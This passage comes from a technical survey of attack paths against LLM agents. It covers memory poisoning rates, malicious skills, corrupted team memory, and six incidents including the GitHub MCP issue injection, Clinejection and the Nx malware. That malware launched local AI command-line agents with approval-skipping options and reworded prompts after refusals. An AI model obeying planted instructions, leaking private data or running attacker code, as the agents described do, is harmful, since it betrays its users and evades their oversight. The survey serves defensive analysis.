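Attacks most often fail at the acting step, but not always. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped most attacks at the writing step, often by explicitly refusing. Graphiti stores whole sessions but returns only short facts extracted from them, which can leave out the attacker's instruction. The reasoning questions were harder to corrupt than the medical ones, probably because agents could work out the answer again themselves.

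The high retrieval rates partly reflect the choice of later tasks. When Pulipaka and colleagues gave agents tasks unrelated to the false memory, retrieval fell from at least 94% to between 13% and 18%. The share of cases in which agents acted on the retrieved memory also fell, from between 60% and 89% to between 6% and 17%. In ordinary use, most tasks have nothing to do with the attack, so low retrieval may be the main limit on its success in any one session.

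The steps also affect each other. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that rewording an attack to make it easier to retrieve reduced successful writes from 59% to 47%. Their own attack, tuned for all three steps, had a write rate of 76.1%, a retrieval rate of 94.2% and an overall success rate of 73.4%. Multiplying the write and retrieval rates, which assumes the two steps are independent, gives only 71.7%. This is lower than the overall rate, so the two steps evidently tend to succeed in the same cases.

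### Stores that already hold legitimate entries

The early success rates depended partly on the memory stores being nearly empty. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on an agent that looks up medical records, trying to make it return another patient's data. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the store was empty, but only about 7% of the time when it held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient.

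The agent in these tests retrieved only three entries per query. When the researchers used four attack entries and let the agent retrieve ten, the success rate rose to 38%. The store began with only six legitimate entries, so retrieving ten returned practically everything in it. The test covered only one pair of patients and older models, but it shows that the result depends strongly on competition for a few retrieval slots.

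Yang and colleagues tested the same effect on GPT-5.6 Luna by loading about 50 harmless conversations into each store before the attack. The table gives the share of later tasks affected, without and with this history.

| Memory system | Corrupted entry retrieved | Attack carried out |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70% → 38% | 8.2% → 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 13% → 5% | 2.7% → 1.5% |
| Letta | 56% → 8% | 14.3% → 0% |
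| Mem0 | 38% → 19% | 6.4% → 2.6% |
| Memora | 74% → 44% | 8.4% → 5.3% |

For A-MEM and Memora, the history made retrieval less likely but hardly changed how often the agent acted on a retrieved entry. Memora's attack success rate was only 5.3% per task, but at least one attack succeeded in 45% of the runs, which had up to 59 later tasks.

A large store does not guarantee protection. Zang and colleagues loaded 1,000 legitimate entries, including the correct answers to the test questions, and still measured a 94% retrieval rate. Their attacker knew the topic of the later questions and wrote the entry to match. The number of legitimate entries probably matters less than how well they match the query compared with the attacker's entry.

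The effect of a corrupted entry also depends on how the system presents it. *Membrane* (2026) describes a store of past safety decisions that helps a guard model judge new requests. Poisoning at a 20% rate raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 2.1% to 2.5%, because the guard rarely retrieved the bad entries and received them as non-authoritative context. By contrast, *AgentCanary* (2026) tested twelve models and found that many agents appear to trust retrieved memory without checking it again.

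### Installed skills

A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. A user who installs a malicious skill writes the attack to the agent's memory, and any task that calls for the skill retrieves it. The attack then depends only on whether the agent acts on it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) treats stored procedures as a higher-impact target than stored facts, because procedures directly govern what an agent does.

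The wording of malicious instructions has a large effect on whether they work. In *SkillJect* (2026), openly malicious instructions failed on all four models tested, but instructions often worked after another agent had watched failed attempts and revised them. *SkillSecurer* (2026) reports success rates of 34% to 57% for the revised attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also cites a separate benchmark, *Skill-Inject* (2026), where success rates were 7% to 17% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 57% to 83% on Gemini models.

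Attackers can also move the harmful part into a skill's scripts. *PhantomSkill* (2026) reports that this worked in 58.8% of trials, while plain instructions in the same skills never worked. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and Tang, 2026) ran candidate malicious skills to check that they worked, and confirmed 94.5% of the code attacks but 75.8% of the prompt injections. An attack graph therefore needs two links from a skill, one for the text the model reads and one for the code it runs, since only attacks through the text depend on persuading the model.

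### After the attacker has gone

Ahn and Chang tested what happens when a defender removes the malicious agent but keeps the team's memory. They replaced the malicious agent with a harmless one before the target question. In a comparison test, the malicious agent was present and made the same claim directly, without a corrupted record to support it.

| Questions | Agent and record | Record only | Agent only |
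|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 32.5% | 22.9% | 3.6% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.5% | 60.2% | 18.1% |
| Medical | 79.1% | 49.3% | 11.9% |

The record misled the team far more often than the agent did. Other agents tended to reject a claim when a single agent made it but accept the same claim when it was part of a past success. A more selective memory system, G-Memory, reduced the record-only rates to between 10% and 18%. The setting favoured the attacker, who knew the question in advance and faced a store built from only ten earlier tasks. The experiment measured wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, not harmful actions.

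The two-agent example has the same problem. Suppose A has already copied the attacker's text into S when an administrator repairs F. An attack graph redrawn from the new configuration no longer contains `controls(attacker, F)`, so none of its rules can derive a harm, and B looks safe. The analyst has to inspect S and add what it contains:

```
Facts after the repair
corrupted(S)
acts_on(B, S)       can_deploy(B)
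```

Under rule 2, B is now redirected, and rule 5 then yields the rogue deployment. The graph from before the repair would have given the right warning, because a monotonic analysis keeps S marked as corrupted after F becomes clean.

If B obeys the entry independently with probability 0.5 in each later run, the chance of at least one rogue deployment in k runs is 1 − 0.5ᵏ, or 50% after one run, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. If a crowded store returned the entry in only 40% of runs, the chance per run would fall to 20%, but the chance of at least one rogue deployment would reach 49% after three runs and 89% after ten. Crowding therefore mostly delays the harm if B keeps running and nobody cleans S.

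If B always reacts to the entry in the same way, the runs are not independent and the chance stays at 50% however many there are. Yang and colleagues' results for Letta are close to this pattern. When all tasks came from one domain, the attack succeeded in 46% of later tasks but in only 51% of runs. Every run had at least two later tasks, so independent outcomes at that rate would have affected at least 71% of runs. Letta can keep an entry in a block of text that it loads into every session, which may explain why the attack tended to succeed repeatedly or not at all.

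### Labels, expiry and clean-up

One defence is to label each memory entry with its source and give less weight to untrusted ones. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested this on a coding assistant with a false claim about a project's database. The claim always misled the assistant with ordinary memory but never with labelled memory. When the claim arrived through a trusted tool, it misled the assistant every time even with labelled memory, unless the system carried the untrusted label through the tool. The labels also led the assistant to reject a true correction from an untrusted source.

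*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) lists three ways an entry can lose its untrusted label: the agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker fabricates other sources that agree with it. In the example, A's summary of the web page could enter S as A's own note. A digital signature would not prevent this, because A is allowed to write to S. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes the same point about hijacked plugins, whose false entries carry valid signatures. *MemLineage* (2026) links each summary to its source document, and the link survived a test in which only the summary reached the second session.

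Expiry has had little real testing. Sunil and colleagues designed a trust score that falls as a memory entry ages, but their experiments did not show whether this helps. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected every candidate entry, so there was nothing to expire. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with a perfect trust score, and 54 of them were malicious.

Corrupted memory is hard to clean up even when an administrator knows something is wrong. Chen and colleagues asked agents to repair their own memory without telling them which entry was false. The agents removed or neutralised the false rule in 86% of cases, but did so without losing any required legitimate memory in only 56%. Results with a single memory system, A-MEM, ranged from 21% to 93% depending on the harness and model.

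When Yang and colleagues' tuned attack surfaced in A-MEM, 63% of the affected sessions contained a copy of the attacker's content made after the original infection, so deleting the original entries would not have removed the content from those sessions. The copies appeared even though the benchmark excluded retrieved text from new entries, so agents were passing the content on through their own replies and actions. Version 2 of the example allows this kind of feedback.

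*memorywire* (2026) compared ways of cleaning a store that contained 30 poisoned entries. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines removing the poison, keeping useful entries and preventing the poison from returning. Scanning for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the false entries looked plausible. Tracing entries to their source and rolling the store back to an earlier state worked better. But no automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in a legitimate entry without also destroying the useful fact in it, so a person had to review those entries. Rolling S back would also erase every honest note that A had written since the corruption began, and the administrator would first have to work out when that was.

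## Incidents in deployed agent systems

In the experiments on memory and on teams of agents, researchers chose the attack and knew where it began. Incidents provide a different test because real attackers take whichever route works. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to trace step by step. Four were real attacks, and the other two, involving GitHub's MCP server and the LangGraph framework, were demonstrations by researchers.

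### Text that any stranger can write

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on most public code repositories. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrated an attack that used such an issue. Researchers planted an instruction in an issue on their own public repository, then asked Claude 4 Opus, connected through GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the same account's private repositories, and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leaked data included the name of a private project, the account holder's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

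No component contained malicious code. The attack needed only one account with access to both public and private repositories. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs observe that many users choose to always allow calls. They recommend limiting an agent to one repository per session. Ordinary software can enforce this limit, which would have blocked this attack path. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls on public repositories for credentials. The scan could stop an access token from leaking, but it probably wouldn't detect other private information, such as a salary.

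Issues were also the likely entry point in a real attack on Cline, a coding assistant. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent that sorted new issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, worked out how a stranger could use it to publish a malicious version of Cline. In the notation of the two-agent example, the path is:

```
1. redirected(Agent)       if anyone_can_write(Issue)
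                           and acts_on(Agent, Issue)
2. runs_code(SortingJob)   if redirected(Agent)
                           and can_call(Agent, Shell)
3. corrupted(Cache)        if runs_code(SortingJob)
                           and can_write(SortingJob, Cache)
4. runs_code(NightlyJob)   if corrupted(Cache)
                           and loads(NightlyJob, Cache)
5. stolen(Token)           if runs_code(NightlyJob)
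                           and holds(NightlyJob, Token)
6. bad_release             if stolen(Token)
                           and can_publish(Token, MainProduct)
```

Here `runs_code` means that the attacker's code runs in that job. The repository's automated jobs share a cache of downloaded files, and the nightly job publishes a test version of Cline. An attacker could not overwrite the cache's entries directly, but could fill it with more than 10 GB of junk so that GitHub deleted the old entries, and then add corrupted ones in their place.

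Only the first two rules depend on how a model responds. Khan tested them on a copy of the repository, and the agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, ran the planted program in every attempt.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, received no useful reply to several messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline's maintainers merged a fix about 30 minutes later, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. They removed the agent, stopped the release jobs from using the cache and replaced their credentials, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still valid to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another agent, on users' machines. The release stayed up for about eight hours, until the maintainers withdrew it and revoked the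 token.

Nobody has confirmed how the attacker got the token. Khan found signs of a corrupted cache in failed nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February and considers the sorting agent the most obvious entry point. The timeline also lists a suspected attacker opening and closing test issues on 31 January, which is consistent with that account but doesn't prove it.

The harm was small for an attack that could have reached millions of developers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the release did not affect Cline's editor extensions. Cline maintains that the release delivered no malicious code, but OSV's public vulnerability database classifies it as malicious (*MAL-2026-1380*, 2026).

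Cline's repair failed in the same way that repairing F fails when the attacker's text remains in S. The 9 February fixes blocked rules 1 and 4, but the attacker already had the token, so rule 6 still applied.

### Suppliers with standing access

The package postmark-mcp let agents send email. It copied the name of an official library from Postmark, an email service, and worked as advertised up to version 1.0.15, according to the security company Koi. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email that agents sent through normal calls to the tool. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also dates the malicious behaviour to this version. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer later deleted the package from npm. Deleting a package from a registry prevents new installations but does not remove installed copies.

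The attack on Salesloft's Drift, a chat agent for sales teams, used access held by the supplier. Customers had given Drift access tokens so that it could read their records in Salesforce, a customer database. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data between 8 and at least 18 August 2025. The attacker then searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

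Salesloft and Salesforce ended this access on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's tokens. Salesloft at first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attacker had also used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer whose attack graph included only the Salesforce connection would have missed that path. In September, Salesloft published findings from Mandiant, Google's security firm. Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens there.

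### A package that called the victim's own agents

The attack on Nx, a widely used tool for building software, began with the title of a pull request. Writing for the maintainers, Strumpflohner (2025) explains in *S1ngularity* that an automated job inserted the title into a shell command, so an attacker could write a title that ran as code. The job held a GitHub token with permission to change the repository. The attacker used this token to replace a script and start the publishing job, which gave the altered script Nx's npm token. The attacker then used the npm token to publish malicious versions of Nx on 26 August 2025.

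Both this path and Khan's path into Cline start with a title typed by a stranger. Nx's maintainers could prevent the injection by passing the title as plain data, but Cline's agent had to interpret titles to do its work. The NCSC describes this difference between SQL injection and prompt injection.

The malicious packages ran a script as soon as a developer installed them. The script collected passwords and tokens directly. It also started any Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q command-line agent it found on the machine, using options meant to skip approval, and instructed the agent to list files that might be worth stealing. The script then uploaded the results to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

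npm removed the packages after about four hours. GitHub hid the public repositories at 9:05 UTC on 27 August, according to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, but by then attackers had had time to copy the data. In a second wave, they used leaked GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. These figures come from Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, which also reports thousands of valid credentials inside the newly exposed repositories.

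### Code hidden in an agent's saved state

LangGraph's checkpointers save an agent's state so the agent can resume later. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) demonstrated a chain of two flaws that let a remote user run commands on the server. The first, an SQL injection in a search filter, let the user add a fake saved state to the results of a database query. The second was in the code that loaded saved states, which would run a command if the state contained one.

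The fake state never entered the database, so scanning the stored entries would have found nothing. The path also involved no language model, although it went through the agent's memory.

The exploit chain worked only if the operator hosted LangGraph themselves, used the SQLite version of the checkpointer, and let users control the filter on a function that returns past states. LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but downloads are a poor measure of how many servers met all three conditions. The developers fixed the first flaw in December 2025, which was enough to break the chain, and the second in March 2026. Porat published the chain in June 2026 and reports no victims.

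### A graph drawn the day before

An analyst looking at each system the day before the attack could have known much of what mattered:

| Case | What the configuration showed | What the graph would have lacked |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub demonstration | One account covered public and private repositories | A rule that an agent may obey an issue |
| Cline | Anyone could trigger an agent that could run commands | A rule that any job can write to the shared cache; the fact that the nightly token could publish the main product |
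| Nx, maintainers | The job's permissions, its use of the title, and a publishing job that other software could start | A rule that text in a title can run as code |
| Nx, users | Installed agents and a logged-in GitHub account | A rule that any program on the machine can start the agent |
| postmark-mcp | A package that handled all outgoing mail | The fact that its developer would turn hostile |
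| Drift | A supplier with access to customer records | The fact that an attacker held its tokens; the keys stored in those records |
| LangGraph | Users could control the search filter | Two flaws, until researchers reported them |

The path into Nx was the easiest to predict. GitHub had already warned about this type of job in its documentation. The job's permissions followed an old default that GitHub had changed for new repositories in February 2023 but left in place for existing ones.

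On the machines of people who installed Nx, malware called the agent and used it as a tool. The agent models in ATAG and similar work lack this link because they draw arrows from agents to the tools they can call.

Several missing items are general rules that an analyst could write once and reuse on many systems, but they are much easier to think of after an attack. The attack path in Cline had also become easier a month before its maintainers added the agent, when GitHub began deleting cache entries as soon as a cache exceeded its limit instead of once a day. A graph based on the older behaviour would still have included the step but overstated how long it took.

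An analyst could have found the attack paths through suppliers without predicting which supplier would turn hostile, by assuming that each one in turn is compromised, as in MulVAL's test for unknown bugs. This analysis would have shown that postmark-mcp could read every email. It would have shown the same for an honest mail package, so it could not have identified the dangerous one.

It would at least have identified where a software update needed checking. Users who had pinned their installation to version 1.0.15 would not have received the added line. Pinning also has gaps. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the security company Corelight in which pinned MCP servers still pulled in new dependencies.

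### Fan-out and self-reproduction

The GitHub and LangGraph demonstrations each followed a single path to one victim. In the other four cases, the attack spread from a shared supplier to multiple victims, although the attackers first had to follow a single path into Nx and Drift, and probably into Cline.

An attacker used a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web host, to read customers' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects, according to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026). TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack* describes a breach of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many language models. The breach involved a poisoned security scanner and more than 2,500 organisations.

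A compromise can reach many victims without spreading from one to another as an epidemic does. Drift's customers did not infect one another, so the graph from Drift to its customers has a spectral radius of 0, as does the graph of a coordinator whose workers never report back. The number of victims depends on how many customers are connected, how long the source stays compromised and how many of those customers are exposed in that time.

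The Nx incident gives a rough idea of how much smaller the harm can be than the reach. Nx is installed about six million times a week, or about 140,000 times in an average four-hour period. Wiz counted just over 1,700 users with leaked secrets. The two figures are not directly comparable, since many installations are automated or use older versions, and secrets may have been collected on some victims' machines without being uploaded.

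Removing the source stops new infections in a fan-out, but stolen credentials can keep causing harm. Nearly 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August and nearly 80% on the evening of the 29th, a recovery rate of about 8% per day. At that rate, half of the remaining tokens would still have worked nine days later. GitHub then revoked tokens centrally, and the share still working fell to about 5% by the evening of 30 August. A single recovery rate δ for the whole incident would be misleading because recovery depended mainly on when GitHub acted.

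Self-reproduction requires each victim to infect others. An attacker could have used the npm tokens leaked in the Nx attack to infect other packages, and almost 100 of them still worked when Wiz published its analysis. The later waves that Wiz describes exposed private repositories but did not spread the malware this way. Package worms do spread this way without needing a language model, and Matsuoka includes them among the attacks that have happened outside the laboratory.

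The evidence for injected text comes from simulation. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its internal testing system, GPT-Red, had found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. None of the real incidents above gives a transmission probability for text that spreads from one agent to another.

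### Model judgment and ordinary credentials

Stolen credentials and software updates caused most of the damage in the four real attacks. No step in the Drift attack depended on a model's judgment, and the postmark-mcp attack only required agents to send mail as usual. Some later attacks didn't depend on a model's judgment either. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes servers that launched malware before an agent had called any tool.

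The Nx malware stole secrets both with and without the help of a model, so the two methods can be compared directly. Wiz found more than 2,000 valid secrets, but fewer than 100 were in the 20,000 files that victims' agents had helped to find. The agents therefore contributed at most about 5% of the valid secrets.

The attacker's attempts to use command-line agents to find sensitive files failed at several points. Only about half of the victims had one of these agents installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because its default settings confined it to the current project's folder. Many other searches covered only Nx's own files, which contained nothing sensitive. The attacker reworded the instructions twice during the attack, and one of the new versions led to refusals. Overall, the searches yielded files from fewer than a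 quarter of the victims, or fewer than about half of those with an agent.

The share of the damage that a step in an attack causes is a poor guide to whether that step is worth blocking. The attack on Nx's users would have leaked almost as many secrets without the agents. In Khan's reconstruction of the Cline attack, however, a single decision by a model gave the attacker the first foothold, and the whole attack path would have failed without it. Stealing the token and publishing the release required no further action by a model.

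Nx and Cline both responded mainly by changing how they handle credentials. Both now tie publishing to their automated build systems instead of relying on a long-lived token, and a person must also approve each Nx release. These changes would help however an intruder got in, but revoking old credentials remains a weak point. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports another case in which attackers used an unrevoked key to steal tokens and publish a malicious package.

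### Missing cases and uncounted failures

Six cases are too few to show how common each type of attack is, and they are not a random sample. Nx and Cline develop their software in public, where outsiders can inspect the failed jobs and altered releases. A company that runs agents internally may never disclose an attack. Several of the investigators also sell security products, which gives them a reason to publicise certain kinds of incident.

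Many victims do not know they have been attacked. Wiz notified more than 50 large organisations affected by the Nx attack, and the vast majority said the notification was their first sign of it.

Attacks that manipulate a model's judgment may be especially easy to miss. An agent that obeys an injected instruction uses its normal account and tools, so its actions may look like ordinary work. By contrast, a stolen token can leave a login from an unfamiliar address, and a malicious release leaves a file that researchers can examine. The finding that most of the damage came through credentials therefore applies only to disclosed incidents, and their share across all incidents could be lower.

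Failed attempts are mostly missing as well, so four successful attacks could have come from five attempts or five thousand. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes decoy systems, set up by Wiz, that recorded attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, including prompt injections. The decoys show that attackers are trying, but not how often they would succeed against a company's real agents.

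Nx is a partial exception, because the malware tried the same step on many machines and posted its results publicly. The count still leaves out machines without GitHub's command-line tool, since the malware could not upload anything from them.

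## When the graph changes while the agent runs

Most of the models so far treat an agent's components and links as fixed, but both can change during a task. At each step, the language model chooses which tool to call next. It may also search a registry and install a tool that nobody had listed. A server can rewrite a tool's description after the user has approved it, and *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) points out that MCP clients have no built-in way to detect the change. The protocol also does not require anyone to log tool calls, so the change may leave no trace.

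Agents can also create sub-agents, pass permissions to them, and alter agents they did not create. Narayan and colleagues cite a 2025 case, documented by the security researcher Rehberger, in which a prompt injection led GitHub Copilot to add a malicious server to the settings of Claude Code, another coding agent. Claude Code loaded the server the next time it started. A graph drawn beforehand would have linked the two agents only if the analyst had noticed that Copilot could write to Claude Code's settings file.

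### Twenty tools and a million combinations

Invariant Labs argue that an analyst must consider the "power set" of an agent's tools, meaning every possible combination, because the agent may combine them in any way. Twenty tools have 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, non-empty combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

If the analyst assumes monotonicity (an attacker never loses a privilege already gained), a single reachability check on the full set of tools covers every subset, so there is no need to examine a million cases separately. Any attack that works with five of the tools also works when the agent has all twenty, because the extra tools take nothing away from the attacker. If the check finds no route to a harm, no smaller set has one. If it does find a route, the derivation shows which tools are involved. Invariant Labs is right that an analysis has to cover every combination of tools,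 and its own method also searches a single graph of all of them.

Some questions still depend on the combination of tools. Choosing which tools to remove with the least disruption to users is a cut-set problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. An extra tool can also make an attack less likely to succeed, for example if the model calls a harmless tool instead of the attacker's. Checking reachability on the full set of tools can't detect such effects because reachability doesn't include success rates.

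A single check of all the tools over-approximates what the agent can do in any one task. Suppose four of the twenty tools bring in untrusted text, three others read private data, and another two send data out. The full set can leak data, so the check flags the agent. But if each task used three tools picked at random, only 24 of the 1,140 possible trios, or about 2%, would contain one tool of each kind. An analyst can get a more precise answer by repeating the check for the tools each task needs. This works only if the harness blocks the other tools and carries nothing over from one task to the next.

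Over-approximation is worse when an agent can discover tools, because the full set then includes every tool it might install. Representing all of these as one imaginary tool with every ability would make nearly every harm reachable in the graph, so the graph wouldn't help the analyst decide what to fix first. Restricting the agent to an approved list makes the full set finite again.

### Privileges that disappear

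Monotonicity often fails in agent systems because an attacker can lose capabilities already gained. The harness clears the context when a session ends, tokens expire, and a model may refuse a request it accepted the day before. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that access to tools be narrow, temporary and revocable, which adds to these losses.

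In the two-agent example, suppose agent A reads the attacker's page on Monday in a session without file access, then gets file access in a new session on Tuesday. If nothing carries over from Monday's session, the attacker's text cannot cause a leak, but a monotonic analysis still treats A as redirected and reports a leak.

A monotonic analysis can also miss a real path, which is more dangerous than that false alarm. This can happen when losing something opens a new path. If a company's search server stops responding, an agent may look for a substitute and install the attacker's. If a long conversation fills the context, the harness may drop the oldest text, which could include an instruction never to send files outside the company. The analysis can miss these paths if its rules require the server to be down or the instruction to be absent. The analyst can avoid this by assuming that the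 loss may already have happened, for example with a rule that the agent can always install a substitute. The analysis then includes the real path, but also more false ones.

### Paths that follow the clock

Network scientists use temporal networks to model links that exist only at certain times. A path in such a network counts only if it follows links in chronological order. The survey *Temporal Networks* (2011) explains that reach is therefore not transitive, so A may be unable to reach B even if A can reach S and S can reach B.

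Suppose B reads the memory store S at 9:00, and A writes the attacker's text to S at 10:00. An ordinary graph has an arrow from A to S and another from S to B, so it shows a path from A to B, even though what A wrote at 10:00 can't have affected what B read at 9:00. If B reads S again at 11:00, the attacker's text can reach it. A claim that A can reach B therefore needs to specify a period of time.

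An ordinary graph cannot distinguish these cases. *Higher-Order Aggregate Networks in the Analysis of Temporal Networks* (2015) gives an example of two temporal networks that produce the same ordinary graph, although only one contains the path. The paper also limits the time between one contact and the next on a path. In an agent system, this limit depends on where the text is. Text in an agent's context can be passed on only until the session ends, while a note in S can be read until someone deletes it.

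Timing also determines how long a defender has to act. *A map of approaches to temporal networks* (2021) describes latency, the time needed to get from one node to another starting at a given moment. Suppose A reads the attacker's page and writes its notes at 9:00 every morning. An administrator has one hour to find the first bad note if B reads S at 10:00 each day, and 23 hours if B reads it at 8:00. The ordinary graph and its cut sets are the same in both cases.

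Over longer periods, time order may rule out few paths. In the data sets examined in *Modern temporal network theory* (2015), time-respecting paths starting early in the records joined between 30% and 100% of all ordered pairs of nodes. If an agent decides for itself when to read and write, the order of those steps also isn't known in advance. A prediction then has to allow for every order, which gives the same paths as the ordinary graph.

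Time order is more useful for agents that run on a fixed schedule and for investigations after an attack. If the logs show that A first read the bad page at 10:00, the administrator does not have to suspect that the page corrupted the notes A wrote before then.

### Agents that create agents

Computer scientists studied changing permissions long before LLM agents existed. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, represent a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Commands check that certain rights are present, then add or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects and objects, but they cannot create new kinds of right. The system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that did not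 already contain it.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a given right can ever appear. Their proof uses access rights to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each subject represents one square of the tape, and its rights record the symbol written there. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. A certain right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine will do so. If commands cannot create anything, an algorithm can decide the question, but it probably still needs exponential time in the worst case.

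Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to this result. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes its four rules:

- Take: a subject with a "take" right over a node can copy that node's rights for itself.
- Grant: a subject with a "grant" right over a node can give that node copies of its own rights.
- Create: a subject can create a new node and have any rights over it.
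- Remove: a subject can give up rights it holds.

An algorithm can test in time linear in the size of the graph whether one node could ever obtain a particular right over another. Subjects can create any number of new nodes, but the algorithm doesn't need to track them because the answer depends only on certain chains of take and grant rights in the original graph.

Creating nodes still gives subjects more options. In one of Snyder's proofs, a subject that holds a right but may not pass it on creates a surrogate, which takes the same right from another holder and passes it on. A rule that forbids agent B to share its deployment permission could fail in the same way if B can create a sub-agent that gets the permission from another holder and shares it.

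Both papers concern access rights in operating systems, so their results apply to LLM agents only by analogy. The 1976 proof suggests that if developers can write any rules for creating sub-agents and passing on permissions, no program can correctly judge the safety of every resulting system. An analyst may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe, as Harrison and colleagues stress. The take-grant result suggests that the analysis can stay fast even with unlimited creation of sub-agents, if the rules for passing on permissions are few and suitably restricted.

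*SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) goes further, arguing that the risk is impossible to quantify in advance. Its reason is that predicting whether an agent will take a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. That conclusion does not follow, because real agents have limited time and money, and researchers can estimate how often an attack works by testing it. Even where an exact answer is impossible, an analyst can often calculate a safe upper bound on the risk.

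One way to handle the sub-agents that agent A could create is to merge them into a single node with every permission that any of them could receive. If the merged node cannot reach a harm, none of the sub-agents can. Harrison and colleagues merge nodes in a similar way to prove that safety is decidable when each command performs only one operation.

Merging is safe only if no rule depends on something being absent or on two agents being different. Suppose a deployment needs approval from two different agents. Merging may leave only one agent, so the graph would show no way to get approval, even though A could create a second approver. The analyst therefore has to drop the requirement that the approvers differ. Specialists can make this kind of mistake too. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li traced an error in the 1976 paper's analysis of one-operation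 systems to a faulty assumption of monotonicity.

The analogy also leaves out much of what makes agents vulnerable. Both theories address whether a subject can gain a right, but a redirected agent can do harm with rights it already has. The theories can help analyse delegation, but prompt injection needs separate rules.

Limits on delegation can greatly reduce what a compromised sub-agent may do. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compared two delegation methods in 2,000 randomised scenarios. With bearer delegation, in which anyone who holds a token can use it, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions. A sub-agent limited to its delegated task could reach 1.5 on average. These figures count permitted actions, not successful attacks, and the researchers' company uses the task-limited method in its own product.

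### Graphs recorded from execution

Software can record links as agents create them, rather than predict every change. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Agent-BOM, which reconstructs an attack afterwards. *CASPIAN* describes a system that looks for cascades while a team of agents is running. ChainWatch is a proposed program that would sit between an agent and its MCP servers and check for suspicious sequences of calls.

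| | Agent-BOM | CASPIAN | ChainWatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Models, tools, memory, inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions and actions | Influence between agents through messages, memory, tools and run-time behaviour | 20 features of each tool call |
| Evaluation | Four staged attacks | 2,908 runs, with and without attacks | Five attacks traced by hand |
| Detection | Reconstructed all four | 79% of attacks, at a 5% false-alarm rate | Not measured |
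| Delay | Works after the event | 74% of attacks detected within five turns | Not measured |
| False alarms | Not measured | Not reported for live alerts | Not measured |

In one of the attacks used to test Agent-BOM, an agent saves a harmful command to its long-term memory as if it were a maintenance rule. In a later session, the agent retrieves the command and deletes its workspace. The audit starts from the deletion, finds the same command in memory, and traces it back to outside input. An ordinary log might show only that the agent used a permitted tool to delete files.

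Li and colleagues wrote the audit rules and staged the attacks themselves. They report no tests on harmless runs, so it is unclear how often the rules would flag normal work as an attack. They acknowledge that missing records can leave a path incomplete, and they assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the recording system.

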